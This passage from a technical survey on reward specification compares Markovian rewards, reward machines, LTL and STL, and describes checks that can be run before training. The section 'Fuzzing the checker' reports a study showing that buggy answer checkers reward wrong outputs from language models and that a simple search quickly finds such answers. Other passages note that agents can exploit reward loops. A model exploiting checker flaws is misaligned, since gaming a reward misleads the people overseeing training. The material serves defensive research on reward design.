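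Their basic example has one decision and two actions. On each attempt, one action leads to the goal with probability p, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent can try again. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and can only guess until it has seen one of the two outcomes. With unlimited time, repeating the right action reaches the goal with certainty, however small p is, and repeating the wrong one never does.

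To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 attempts if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number is enough. The formula "eventually reach the goal" has this problem, and so does "never enter the trap".

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective allows such a guarantee in every environment if and only if there is a fixed number N such that the first N steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the objective. The cup formula fails this condition for two reasons. After any number of steps without *shelved*, the robot might still deliver the cup, and after any number of steps without *vase*, it might still touch the vase.

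The theorem is about the worst case. In a kitchen where a bad route hits the vase every tenth time, the robot will find out quickly. But going 10,000 steps without touching the vase doesn't by itself show that it never will. The team also ran several existing learning algorithms on environments with different values of p, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

An ordinary discounted reward avoids the problem because the distant future hardly matters. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its value. This makes the objective learnable, and it is also why discounting favours the direct route to the shelf.

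### Ways around the problem

The simplest remedy is *finite-trace* temporal logic, which uses the same operators but evaluates the formula on a run that ends. If each attempt lasts at most 300 steps, 300 steps are always enough to decide the cup formula, and guarantees are possible again under Yang and colleagues' result. The automaton then works like an ordinary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the formula. However, the formula no longer covers anything after step 300, and some formulas change their meaning. For example, G F *shelved* means on an infinite run that the cup is on the shelf again and again, but on a finite run it only means that the cup is there at the last step.

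Standard LTL can express deadlines too, but awkwardly. Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms. Such formulas are much shorter in specification languages whose operators have built-in time limits.

Knowing more about the environment also helps. If an engineer can rule out events with a probability below 0.001, the formula for N gives a finite number. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite provides a learning algorithm with a guarantee under this kind of assumption. For the cup, the engineer would need to know how rare an accidental contact can be, which is hard to establish on a real robot.

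Another remedy is to replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. The time taken to reach the shelf then doesn't matter, so in the first example the detour averages 1 and the direct route 0.7. But a reward of 1 for each accepting step can still favor the wrong action. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, the safe action averages 0.5 and the risky one 0.6.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that a translation into average reward that preserves the best policy always exists if the reward has finite memory, in the form of a reward machine. No general translation does this if the reward has no memory. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in the limit. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem, because convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee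 how good the policy is after any finite number of steps.

### Signal temporal logic and graded scores

An LTL formula for putting a cup on a shelf is false both for a robot that drops the cup just short of the shelf and for one that never moves. A reward based only on the formula's truth value is sparse, with the drawbacks described earlier. Signal temporal logic (STL) can provide a graded reward because its basic statements are about numbers.

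In *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a basic STL statement has the form μ(s) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the measured signals. The temporal operators carry time bounds. F_[a,b] φ means φ holds at some time between a and b time units from now, and G_[a,b] φ means it holds throughout that interval.

For the cup, let z be its height above the table, d its distance from its place on the shelf, and v the distance between the robot and the vase, all in metres. One possible formula, with times in seconds, is

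F_[0,10]( z − 0.05 ≥ 0 ∧ F_[0,10]( 0.05 − d ≥ 0 ) ) ∧ G_[0,20]( v − 0.03 ≥ 0 ).

The cup must be at least 5 centimetres above the table within ten seconds, and no more than 5 centimetres from its place within ten seconds after that. The robot must stay at least 3 centimetres from the vase for 20 seconds. Using height to represent *held* is itself a grounding decision, since a cup balanced on the robot's elbow would also count as held.

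The *robustness score* measures how clearly a run satisfies or violates the formula. The score of a basic statement is the value of μ. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. F takes the highest score in its time interval, and G takes the lowest. A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it doesn't.

Suppose the system measures a run every five seconds:

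| Time | z | d | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 s | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 s | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 15 s | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 20 s | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The outer F takes the best score from any moment in the first ten seconds. At 10 seconds, the height statement scores 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the best later value of 0.05 − d is 0.03, at 20 seconds. The smaller of the two is 0.03, and neither 0 nor 5 seconds gives a better result. The vase part scores its lowest value, 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04. The whole run therefore scores 0.03, the smaller of 0.03 and 0.04.

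If d is 0.12 at 15 seconds and 0.10 at 20 seconds, the score becomes −0.05. If the cup never leaves the table, the score is −0.55. These scores give a learner a signal that the second failure is much worse than the first, whereas both would count the same in LTL.

An MPC planner can use the robustness score to rank candidate plans. In reinforcement learning, the agent can receive the score as a reward at the end of each run. The score depends on history, so the agent needs some memory, such as the smallest distance to the vase so far.

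Some improvements don't change the score, because only the worst part of the formula counts. In the run that scores −0.05, the robot could pass the vase at 20 centimetres instead of 7 without changing the score. Units matter too. If the first run passed the vase at 1 centimetre, it would score −0.02, which is better than the −0.05 for a cup left 10 centimetres from its place. These scores can be compared directly because both are distances. If the formula also limited the gripper's speed, scoring would involve comparing metres with metres per second, and an engineer would have to choose a conversion factor, which works much like a weight in a reward template.

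Translating sentences into STL is also harder than translating them into LTL, because the model has to get the numbers right. "Within half an hour, above 10,000 feet and at a speed of at least 200 knots" might become

F_[0,1800]( altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89 ),

with times in seconds, altitude in metres and speed in metres per second. Ye and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to call a calculator and a unit converter for this purpose. On their benchmark, 51% of its English translations matched the reference formula, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.7. Part of that gap came from strict matching. When people judged whether 100 of the formulas had the right meaning, both models scored 53%.

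Some of the errors would leave the vase unprotected. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows a fine-tuned Llama model translating "remains less than 0.3" with F instead of G. In the cup formula, the same mistake would produce F_[0,20]( v − 0.03 ≥ 0 ). The first run begins 40 centimetres from the vase, so this part of the formula would score at least 0.37 no matter what the arm did afterwards.

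## Which goals can each form express?

Writing G instead of F fixes that vase clause, because STL has a formula for what the person meant. But some goals have no correct translation into a given form, however good the translator is. Which goals these are depends on how "express" is defined.

### Picking out good policies or ranking all of them

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of individual runs. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all earn the highest possible return and every other policy earns less. It expresses a ranking if the returns put the policies or runs in the desired order.

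A ranking of policies specifies more than a set of the best ones. "Deliver the cup without touching the vase" may be enough to identify the best policies, but it doesn't specify whether standing still is better than delivering the cup and brushing the vase. Training often stops short of the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

For each kind of goal, Abel and colleagues found examples that no Markovian reward can express. In one, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. Another needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot carries cups back and forth between a table and a shelf and can use either hand at each place. The person wants it to use one hand at the table and the other at the shelf, and doesn't care which is which. If LR means "left at the table, right at the shelf", then LR and RL are acceptable, and LL and RR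 are not.

- LR must earn more than LL. These policies differ only at the shelf, so the right hand has to earn more there than the left.
- RL must earn more than RR. These policies also differ only at the shelf, so the left hand has to earn more there than the right.

No Markovian reward meets both conditions, because the reward for a step at the shelf can't depend on which hand the robot used at the table.

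Whether a reward can express a goal can depend on how "express" is defined. Suppose the robot only has to use its left hand in at least one of the two places, so that LL, LR and RL are all acceptable. If the definition requires these three policies to earn equal returns, the reward fails because RR must then earn the same return too. But if they only have to earn a higher return than RR, a reward of 1 for every use of the left hand is enough.

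Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues randomly chose sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also proved that a goal may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. An engineer who wants one reward function for ten kitchens may therefore find that none exists, even if there is a suitable one for each kitchen.

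### Comparing the rankings

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of defining an objective. One covers another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Markovian rewards and reward machines rank policies by expected discounted return, and LTL ranks them by the probability that a run satisfies the formula. The table shows the results for these three.

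| Does the form on the left cover the form above? | Markovian reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward | yes | no | no |
| Reward machine | yes | yes | no |
| LTL | no | no | yes |

A reward machine can express any Markovian reward with a single state. It can also express the task with two hands by storing which hand the robot used last and giving a reward of 1 whenever the hand changes. In LTL, the same task is G((*left* → X *right*) ∧ (*right* → X *left*)).

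Subramani and colleagues use an environment with a safe state and a trap to show that LTL can produce a ranking that reward machines can't. Suppose a robot waits next to the vase, and its policy gives it a fixed probability α of touching the vase at each step. Nothing the robot does after the first touch matters. The LTL formula is G ¬*vase*. For comparison, a simple reward of 1 for every step that begins with the vase untouched gives an expected return of 1 / (1 − γ(1 − α)).

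| Chance of touching the vase at each step (α) | Probability that G ¬*vase* holds | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 99.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Over an infinite run, even a one-in-a-million chance of contact per step makes contact certain. The formula therefore ranks the policy with α = 0 above all the others, which it ranks equally.

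No reward machine can produce this ranking. If one did, every policy with α above zero would have the same return, v. But as α shrinks towards zero, the robot's behaviour over the first few thousand steps becomes almost identical to its behaviour under the policy with α = 0, and discounting makes everything later negligible. The returns must therefore approach the return of the policy with α = 0, which must also be v. The policy that never touches the vase would then tie with the others instead of ranking above them.

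Rewards can also express some preferences that an LTL formula cannot, even in an environment with one state and three actions. Suppose a robot can set a cup down in the middle of the table, set it down near the edge or drop it on the floor, and the person prefers these in that order. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 produce this ranking. Nothing in this environment is random, so each policy generates a single run, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that run. At least two of the three policies must therefore tie. If outcomes were random, a formula could separate more policies, because it might hold with probability 0.9 under one and 0.7 under another.

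The policies in this comparison choose actions based only on the current environment state. Subramani and colleagues point out that allowing policies to depend on history would not change any "no" entry, because a form that can't produce a given ranking of the simpler policies can't produce it within a larger set that includes them. Some other formalisms, such as an arbitrary function that assigns a number to every run, can express everything that the three in the table can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these in general.

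### Is LTL more expressive than reward machines?

Papers often state that linear temporal logic (LTL) can express more goals than reward machines can. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) calls reward machines strictly weaker than LTL, and *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) describes the goals LTL addresses as a superset of those reward machines can handle.

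These statements are about which sets of runs each form can single out. They are right that LTL can place conditions on a run that never ends, such as returning to the charger again and again. But a reward machine also assigns numbers, so it can rank the three ways of putting down a cup. LTL also can't single out some sets of runs that a machine can. A machine with two alternating states can check whether the robot is at its charger at every second step, whatever it does in between, but no LTL formula about being at the charger can state this condition.

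For tasks that end, reward machines can express every goal that LTL can, since a program can convert any finite-trace formula into a reward machine. *Skill Machines* (2022) notes that this also works for formulas about infinite runs if a finite part of the run can confirm or refute them. The same runs succeed after the conversion, but discounting can still change which policy is best when outcomes are random, so *Skill Machines* assumes a deterministic environment.

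Reward machines can also express conditions on infinite runs if only the best policies matter and the agent maximises average instead of discounted reward. This follows from the translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. LTL is therefore more expressive than reward machines only for conditions on infinite runs, and only if one ignores what numerical rewards can express.

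It is also doubtful that many people want the ranking that LTL alone can produce. Most vase owners would much prefer a robot that touches the vase once in a million steps to one that touches it immediately. The ranking is a poor guide for training because the agent gets no reward for reducing α from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

### "Never" or "never until the task ends"

The two readings of the vase clause differ only in whether the ban still applies after delivery. In the reward machine for the cup, the ban ends at delivery, as it does in the coffee task by Toro Icarte and colleagues. The same is true of the reward code if the episode ends when `done` becomes true. The vase term in a template is only a penalty, but it applies for as long as the planner uses that reward, which may be long after delivery.

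An engineer can extend the ban past delivery, because the definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues allows machines without terminal states. In the cup machine, Done would become an ordinary state with a transition to Failed when *vase* is true. This transition needs a negative reward, because the robot has already received its reward of 1 for the delivery. If the penalty is −1 and γ = 0.99, touching the vase 10 steps after delivery reduces the return, measured from the moment of delivery, by 0.90. Touching it after 500 steps reduces the return by only 0.007.

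Both runs fail equally under the formula with G ¬*vase*, and both succeed under the formula in which the ban ends on delivery. The extended reward machine lies between the two because it covers contact at any time but gives late contact very little weight. If the person means "not while you are in my kitchen tonight", a finite-trace formula that covers the whole evening is closer to that meaning than any of these.

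### What a reward machine can store

The only memory in a reward machine is its current state. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the consequence in terms of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. A reward machine can make the reward depend on history only by sorting histories into finitely many groups, each described by a regular expression. The cup machine uses four:

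- Start: any number of steps with neither *held* nor *vase*.
- Grasped: a Start history, then a step with *held* but not *vase*, then any number of steps with neither *shelved* nor *vase*.
- Done: a Grasped history, then a step with *shelved* but not *vase*.
- Failed: a Start or Grasped history, then a step with *vase*.

Anything that happens after Done or Failed leaves the group unchanged.

Reward machines can't express goals that require counting without an upper limit. Suppose a robot should take some cups out of a cupboard and later put the same number back, and its sensors show only the cup in its hand. If a reward machine has ten states, at least two of the eleven possible counts from 0 to 10 cups must lead to the same state, say three and seven. If the robot then puts three cups back, the machine passes through the same states and gives the same rewards in both cases, although the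 robot has finished the job in only one of them. The same argument applies to machines with more states, using larger numbers of cups.

If the cupboard holds at most 12 cups, a reward machine can track the count with one state for each possible number. The machine doesn't need to count at all if the environment state already includes the number of cups in the cupboard. For household tasks, the machine's size is therefore usually a bigger obstacle than the theorem.

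More often, the propositions limit what a reward machine or formula can express. Subramani and colleagues let both forms refer to every individual transition of the environment, but the cup machine and the cup formula refer only to *held*, *shelved* and *vase*. Neither can rank passing the vase at 30 centimetres above passing it at one centimetre unless an engineer adds a proposition for the distance.

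### Machines with counters and variables

Several extensions give reward machines more memory. Numeric reward machines add quantities, pushdown reward machines add a stack, and counting reward automata add counters. A counting reward automaton with two or more counters can carry out any computation that a computer can.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language developed for checking running software, in which a specification can store values in variables. For the cupboard, the specification would add 1 to a variable for every cup the robot takes out, subtract 1 for every cup it puts back, and report success when the variable returns to zero. It could also store a position, which would allow the goal "put the cup back exactly where you found it". An ordinary reward machine would need a separate state for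 every place the cup might have been.

In one experiment, an agent on a grid reads a number between 1 and 10 at square A, visits B and C, and then has to visit D that many times. An agent given a specification with variables learned the task for all ten numbers. Agents with counting reward automata failed for numbers above three, but only because the researchers had defined those automata for numbers up to three. An engineer could have extended the automata by adding a case for each number, whereas the specification with variables stays the same length. The result is therefore better evidence that variables are convenient than that they can express more goals.

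With this extra memory, the specification has infinitely many possible states if n can grow without limit, so the usual proof that tabular Q-learning finds an optimal policy no longer applies. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the numbers in their experiments small.

### Where code and templates belong

Reward code that reads only the latest transition is a Markovian reward, however long the program is. For example, it can't make a robot use different hands at the table and the shelf unless the transition includes a record of which hand the robot used last. The systems that restrict a language model to the simulator's existing variables therefore have the same limits as Markovian reward, except where one of those variables happens to record the past.

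One extra variable is enough for the two hands, just as `was_held` was enough to track the order of events in the cup task. With unlimited variables, code can compute any reward that a program can work out from the history so far, so it can imitate any reward machine, count cups and store positions. It still can't produce the ranking in which every chance of touching the vase is equally bad. The argument about reward machines depends only on discounting and on rewards staying within fixed limits, so it also applies to code with memory.

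The policy must also receive the memory as an input. Donnelly and colleagues tested this on the grid task with the number fixed at 1. When the agent is next to C, stepping onto C is right if the agent has already visited A and B, and a failure otherwise. Agents that received the state of the specification as an input learned to succeed every time within 1,000 episodes. Agents in an earlier system, which received rewards based on the same specification but not its state, did not learn the task reliably.

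Showing the policy the entire history would solve this in principle. But the history grows with every step, so the agent would never see the same input twice, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards that depend on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. In practice, somebody has to choose a few variables that summarise the relevant parts of the history. A reward machine makes this choice explicit, while in code the relevant variable may be anywhere in the program.

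A reward template is narrower than Markovian code, because the language model can only weight terms that engineers have prepared. Suppose the person says "put the cup on either shelf", and the shelves are one metre apart. The template has a squared distance for each shelf. If x is the cup's distance from the left shelf along the line between them, and both weights are 1, the penalty is

x² + (1 − x)².

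This equals 1 at either shelf and 0.5 halfway between them, so the planner would hold the cup in mid-air. Other weights move the best point along the line, but that point is at a shelf only if the other shelf's weight is zero. The language model can choose a shelf itself, but then the robot can't pick whichever is easier to reach. Reward code can express the choice with one call to `min` on the two distances, and LTL can express it with one "or".

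Templates that a language model can arrange in stages, like those of Lu and colleagues, can also represent order. They resemble a reward machine with a separate template in each state.

### Goals of degree

"Put the cup down gently" has no natural boundary between success and failure. Reward code and templates can use the speed of impact directly, and so can a reward machine whose states supply reward functions. LTL would need a threshold, such as "slower than five centimetres per second", and would treat every speed below it as equal. STL also needs a threshold, but its robustness score measures how far the speed is from it. Subramani and colleagues count STL as equivalent to LTL when time advances in steps, which is correct for whether a formula is true but not for the robustness score.

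*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of finite-trace temporal logic in which a proposition such as *gentle* can have any value from 0 to 1. "Not" turns a value x into 1 − x, while "and" and "eventually" work as in the robustness score. A program converts the formula into a machine that stores the highest and lowest values so far and gives a reward at every step. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with these machines did at least as well as agents trained with true-or-false versions, and better in some environments. Prohibitions remain strict, because once the robot violates a pure safety formula, the machine gives zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run.

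As with the robustness score, though, only the lowest-scoring part of the formula counts, so extra gentleness can't make up for a low score on speed. A person who would accept a slightly slower robot for a much gentler one needs a weighted sum, and has to decide how many seconds a softer landing is worth. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to assign a meaningful number to how bad it is to scuff a wall or drop a clean fork.

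Some preferences don't fit any of the four forms. For example, a person may want a clean delivery in at least 95% of runs and not care about improvements beyond that. All four forms rate a policy by assigning a number to each run and taking the average. If a clean run scores c and any other run scores d, a policy that delivers cleanly with probability p scores d + p(c − d) on average. Policies with success rates of 96% and 99% score the same only if c equals d, but then a policy with a 50% success rate also gets that score. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function from runs to numbers can express such a threshold. An engineer can still enforce it outside the reward, for instance by measuring the success rate and ending training once it reaches 95%.

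Another example is absolute priority, where contact with the vase must be as unlikely as possible and speed matters only between equally safe policies. Subramani and colleagues show that, in general, no assignment of numbers to policies can reproduce such a ranking. However large the weight on the vase, the agent would accept a small enough increase in risk for a faster delivery.

Such preferences are arguably unreasonable. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy four conditions of rationality chooses as if maximising the average of some number assigned to each outcome. Absolute priority violates one of these conditions, continuity, since the person would not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of touching the vase to save an hour. Few people live that way, and someone who gives this instruction may really mean that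 touching the vase should carry a very large penalty.

"Walk gracefully" is difficult for a different reason. The theorems assume that somebody already has a ranking and show whether a form can reproduce it. For a graceful walk, a person can usually say which of two videos looks better, but can't write down the rule behind the judgement. Reward code can combine substitutes for grace, such as low energy use, symmetrical steps and smooth acceleration, and a template can do the same if engineers have prepared those terms. A reward machine or formula would need a proposition *graceful* and a program to decide when it is true.

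Researchers can instead train a neural network to predict people's judgements and use its output as the reward. An earlier project cited by Subramani and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips this way. But such networks usually score one transition at a time, so the learned reward is Markovian again. The rhythm of a walk extends over several steps, so the network can score it only if its input includes enough of the recent movement.

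## What can be checked before training starts?

Even when a form can express an instruction exactly, the language model may write something else in it. Training often reveals such a mistake, but a run can take hours, and on a physical robot it may cost a vase. Earlier checks are cheaper, and they answer three separate questions:

- *Is the object well formed?* A parser can tell whether Python code is valid or whether G ¬*vase* is a formula.
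- *Does it have the properties it should have?* For example, some run should satisfy a formula, and a reward machine shouldn't let the agent collect reward by going round in circles.
- *Does it match what the person meant?* F ¬*vase* is well formed and free of contradictions, but it hardly protects the vase.

In all four forms, a program can check whether the translation is well formed. The forms differ mainly in how many properties a program can prove. To check whether the translation expresses the goal, a program can only compare it with something a person has supplied, such as example runs or a reference formula.

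### Running reward code and ranking runs

Reward code needs the same checks as any software. A parser finds syntax errors, and another program can confirm that the code reads only variables that the simulator provides. The system then runs the code on a few states in a sandbox, a closed-off process with a time limit, to check that it returns an ordinary number every time. Text2Reward's automatic corrections removed nearly all errors of this kind. Code that passes these checks can still be useless, as were the rewards that Claude Code wrote for Ant.

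Proving much more is hard, because no procedure can decide for every possible Python program whether it ever gives a positive reward while the robot touches the vase. An engineer can instead test the code on particular runs. For the cup program, a small test set might contain a clean delivery, the same delivery with a brush against the vase, a run where the elbow shoves the cup onto the shelf, and a run where the arm holds the cup above the shelf for 400 steps. The clean delivery should have the highest return.

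The test has to add up rewards the same way the learner does. Without discounting, hovering for 400 steps earns almost 8 and a delivery in 50 steps earns about 5.5, so the cup program would fail. With the discount factor of 0.99, hovering earns less than 2 and the delivery more than 3.

Some systems rank runs automatically. *PROF* (2025) uses a few expert demonstrations and many other recorded runs. It counts how often an expert run scores higher than the other runs, and higher than copies of itself with random noise added. The other recorded runs are essential because a reward that only penalised jerky motion would probably pass the comparison with noisy copies, even though it doesn't depend on the cup. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system for a racing game that compares each new reward program with stored preferences between earlier agents, and trains new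 agents only on the best-scoring programs. This filter can't be used in the first round because no preferences have been stored yet.

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking test on a physical robot. People steered the robot by remote control through three tasks, and the team recorded 25 successful and 25 failed runs of each. Pairing every success with every failure gives 625 pairs per task. A reward program gets a pair right if the successful run has the higher average reward per step, so random guessing would get 50% right.

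| Reward code | Pick up a cube | Lift a pot | Open scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 62.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| With causal guidance | 99.6% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the code in both rows. To produce the guidance, the researchers had trained policies on a range of simulated hand tasks, varying the weights on the reward terms, and estimated which terms influence success. The prompt listed these influences and included an instruction to give every other term a weight of zero.

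The unguided result shows that a reward program can run without errors and still barely distinguish success from failure. The guided result is less general than it looks, because the guidance required many training runs and two of the three tasks have counterparts in the team's simulated suite. Yang and colleagues did not train a policy on the physical robot with these rewards. An optimiser searches for runs that no human operator would produce, and a reward that ranks 50 recorded runs perfectly may still score those runs wrongly.

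A more detailed instruction doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write reward code for simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. They ranked 500 runs by the generated reward and by a hidden reference reward, then scored how well the two rankings agreed. The score is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

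In the most favourable condition, another model had read the reference code and described it in detail. The score was 1.00 for a traffic objective that only maximises average speed, but 0.17 for one that also rewards safe distances. It was 0.21 for an insulin objective focused on health risks, meaning that the two rewards agreed on about 60% of pairs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better results on the insulin objective by asking Gemini for comparisons instead of a finished program. Gemini first defined a few features, then repeatedly chose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and a solver found feature weights that fit its choices. With the same description, the insulin score rose to 0.84, but the score on the difficult traffic objective reached only 0.20.

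### Fuzzing the checker

Fuzzing means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed programs that decide whether a language model's answer earns a reward. These checkers grade maths answers, short programs, and tool calls written in JSON. Ray planted realistic bugs in them, such as accepting the first number anywhere in an answer, and wrote a stricter version of each checker. Ray then ran every awkward answer through both versions.

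The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. Examining where the checkers disagree also shows what to repair. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong maths answers accepted from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero.

Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates are weak evidence of how common such bugs are, but they show how easily an optimiser could find one. In 94 of 100 attempts, a simple search needed at most two tries to find a wrong maths answer that earned a reward. An existing open-source checker, math-verify, also accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, because the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer.

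The same method could test whether *held* is accurate. A fuzzer could place the closed gripper at thousands of positions around the cup and compare the five-centimetre rule with a stricter rule that requires contact on both fingers. An agent might exploit any position that satisfies only the five-centimetre rule. But a grip too weak to lift the cup might satisfy both rules, and the comparison would not reveal this error.

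### Checking a template

In a reward template, the language model can only use terms that engineers wrote, so a program can check that each function and object in its answer is on a list and that each number is within its permitted range. For example, if 1 means that a faucet is fully open, the program would reject a call that sets the faucet to 1.5.

If the model also chooses weights, the program should check their signs. With a weight of −5 instead of 5, the vase row of the cup template would reward contact. A scale check compares the largest values that the terms can reach. When the cup is 60 centimetres from its place, the shelf row gives a penalty of 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 per step, while the vase row's penalty is at most 5 × 0.0025 = 0.0125. A program could flag this ratio of 144 to 1 before the planner sends the arm through the vase. The check requires the range of each term, which engineers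 can often derive from the robot's dimensions.

These checks guarantee that every term comes from the list, but not that the model has included every term the task needs. They would have passed GPT-4's reward for opening a drawer, which left out bringing the hand to the handle. Engineers can make some terms required. They can also run the planner in simulation, since MPC needs no training.

### Checking a reward machine

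A program can check a reward machine exhaustively because the machine is finite. The cup task's three propositions allow eight labels, and the robot can leave only two of the machine's states, so the program has 16 cases to check.

*Determinism.* In each case, at most one transition may apply. If the condition for a grasp lacked "not *vase*", the label {*held*, *vase*} would match two transitions. Conditions on numbers are harder to check because a program can't list every possible observation and must instead show that none satisfies two conditions at once. Krug and Neider prove that their learning method produces only deterministic machines.

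*Reachability.* The program follows the transitions from the initial state and reports any state it can't reach. If it also checked that each reward belongs to an existing transition, it would catch the error in ARM-FM's diamond machine. Even if a state is reachable in the machine, the agent may never reach it in the kitchen, because a faulty sensor could keep *held* false forever.

*Profitable loops.* The program adds up the rewards around every loop. It would flag the grasp-and-release loop in ARM-FM's robot-arm machine. Whether looping is worth more than finishing depends on how many steps each takes, which the machine doesn't specify.

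A program can check whether two reward machines are equivalent by running them side by side on every label from every pair of states they can reach together. Two four-state machines with eight possible labels need at most 16 × 8 = 128 comparisons. If the rewards differ, the program returns a sequence of labels that shows the difference. For example, {*held*}, { }, {*shelved*} earns 1 in the cup machine and 0 in a version that forbids putting the cup down on the way.

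If two machines with m and n states differ on which label sequences count as success, they differ on at least one sequence of at most m + n − 2 labels, so the limit of 15 labels in *RM-VLM* is enough to compare machines with up to eight states each. Passing this comparison is strong evidence that the translation is correct, but the comparison requires a reference machine, and anyone who already has one doesn't need a language model to translate the goal.

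Creus Castanyer and colleagues relied on their GPT-4o critic to find unreachable states and unintended loops. A short program can prove whether either problem is present, and it uses less compute. A language model may still notice problems that nobody thought to program a check for.

### Contradictions and differences between formulas

A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one run makes it true. A program can check this by building the automaton and searching for a path that visits an accepting state again and again. The check can miss impossible goals unless the engineer includes known facts about the robot. For example, F(*held* ∧ *shelved*) is satisfiable as pure logic, but no real run satisfies it if *shelved* requires the gripper to have let go, as in the cup program. The check detects this if the engineer adds G ¬(*held* ∧ *shelved*).

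The opposite fault is a formula that every run satisfies, and a program finds it by testing whether the negation is satisfiable. F ¬*vase* passes this test, since a robot that touched the vase at every step would violate it. But if the engineer adds the fact that the arm starts away from the vase, no possible run violates the formula, and the test catches the mistake of writing "eventually" instead of "always" in the vase clause.

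Two formulas are *equivalent* if no run satisfies one and violates the other. The program searches for such a run and, if it finds one, returns it as an example. As with reward machines, this check helps most when a reference formula exists.

Example runs are easier to supply, but a test needs both a good run and a bad one. In the warehouse scenario of English and colleagues, 71% of the best system's formulas accepted the good run and 75% rejected the bad one, but only 46% did both.

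Two runs may still be too few. Suppose the good run for the cup is { }, {*held*}, {*shelved*}, and the bad run is {*held*}, {*vase*}, {*shelved*}. The formula F *held* ∧ F *shelved* ∧ G ¬*vase* passes both tests but ignores the order of the steps. A third run would expose the mistake if the arm shoved the cup onto the shelf, then lifted it off and dropped it.

### "Whenever asked, eventually deliver"

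A formula can also be true for a trivial reason, which logicians call *vacuity*. "Whenever someone asks for the cup, eventually deliver it" becomes

G(*asked* → F *delivered*).

| Run | Is the formula true? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| {*asked*}, { }, {*delivered*}, then nothing | yes | The robot answered the request. |
| {*asked*}, then nothing | no | The robot ignored the request. |
| Nothing happens at any step | yes | Nobody asked. |

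In the last run, the formula is true only because an "if … then" statement holds whenever its first part is false. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces this problem to a 1994 paper that called it "antecedent failure".

To detect vacuous satisfaction, a program generates a second formula in which the precondition never occurs, here G ¬*asked*. Any run that satisfies this formula satisfies the original one vacuously. If all the recorded runs do so, they provide no evidence about deliveries. Either nobody made a request during the recordings, or there is a grounding error, which this check can uncover, and the labelling function failed to recognise the requests, for instance because the microphone was off.

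*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the check to formulas with time limits. Its example, in the notation used here, is

G_[0,5]( *asked* → F_[0,10] *delivered* ).

The second formula is then G_[0,5] ¬*asked*. A run in which the only request comes after six seconds satisfies this formula, so the original formula is vacuously true even if the robot never delivers. An engineer who expected the original formula to cover the whole evening would learn from the check that it covers only requests in the first five seconds.

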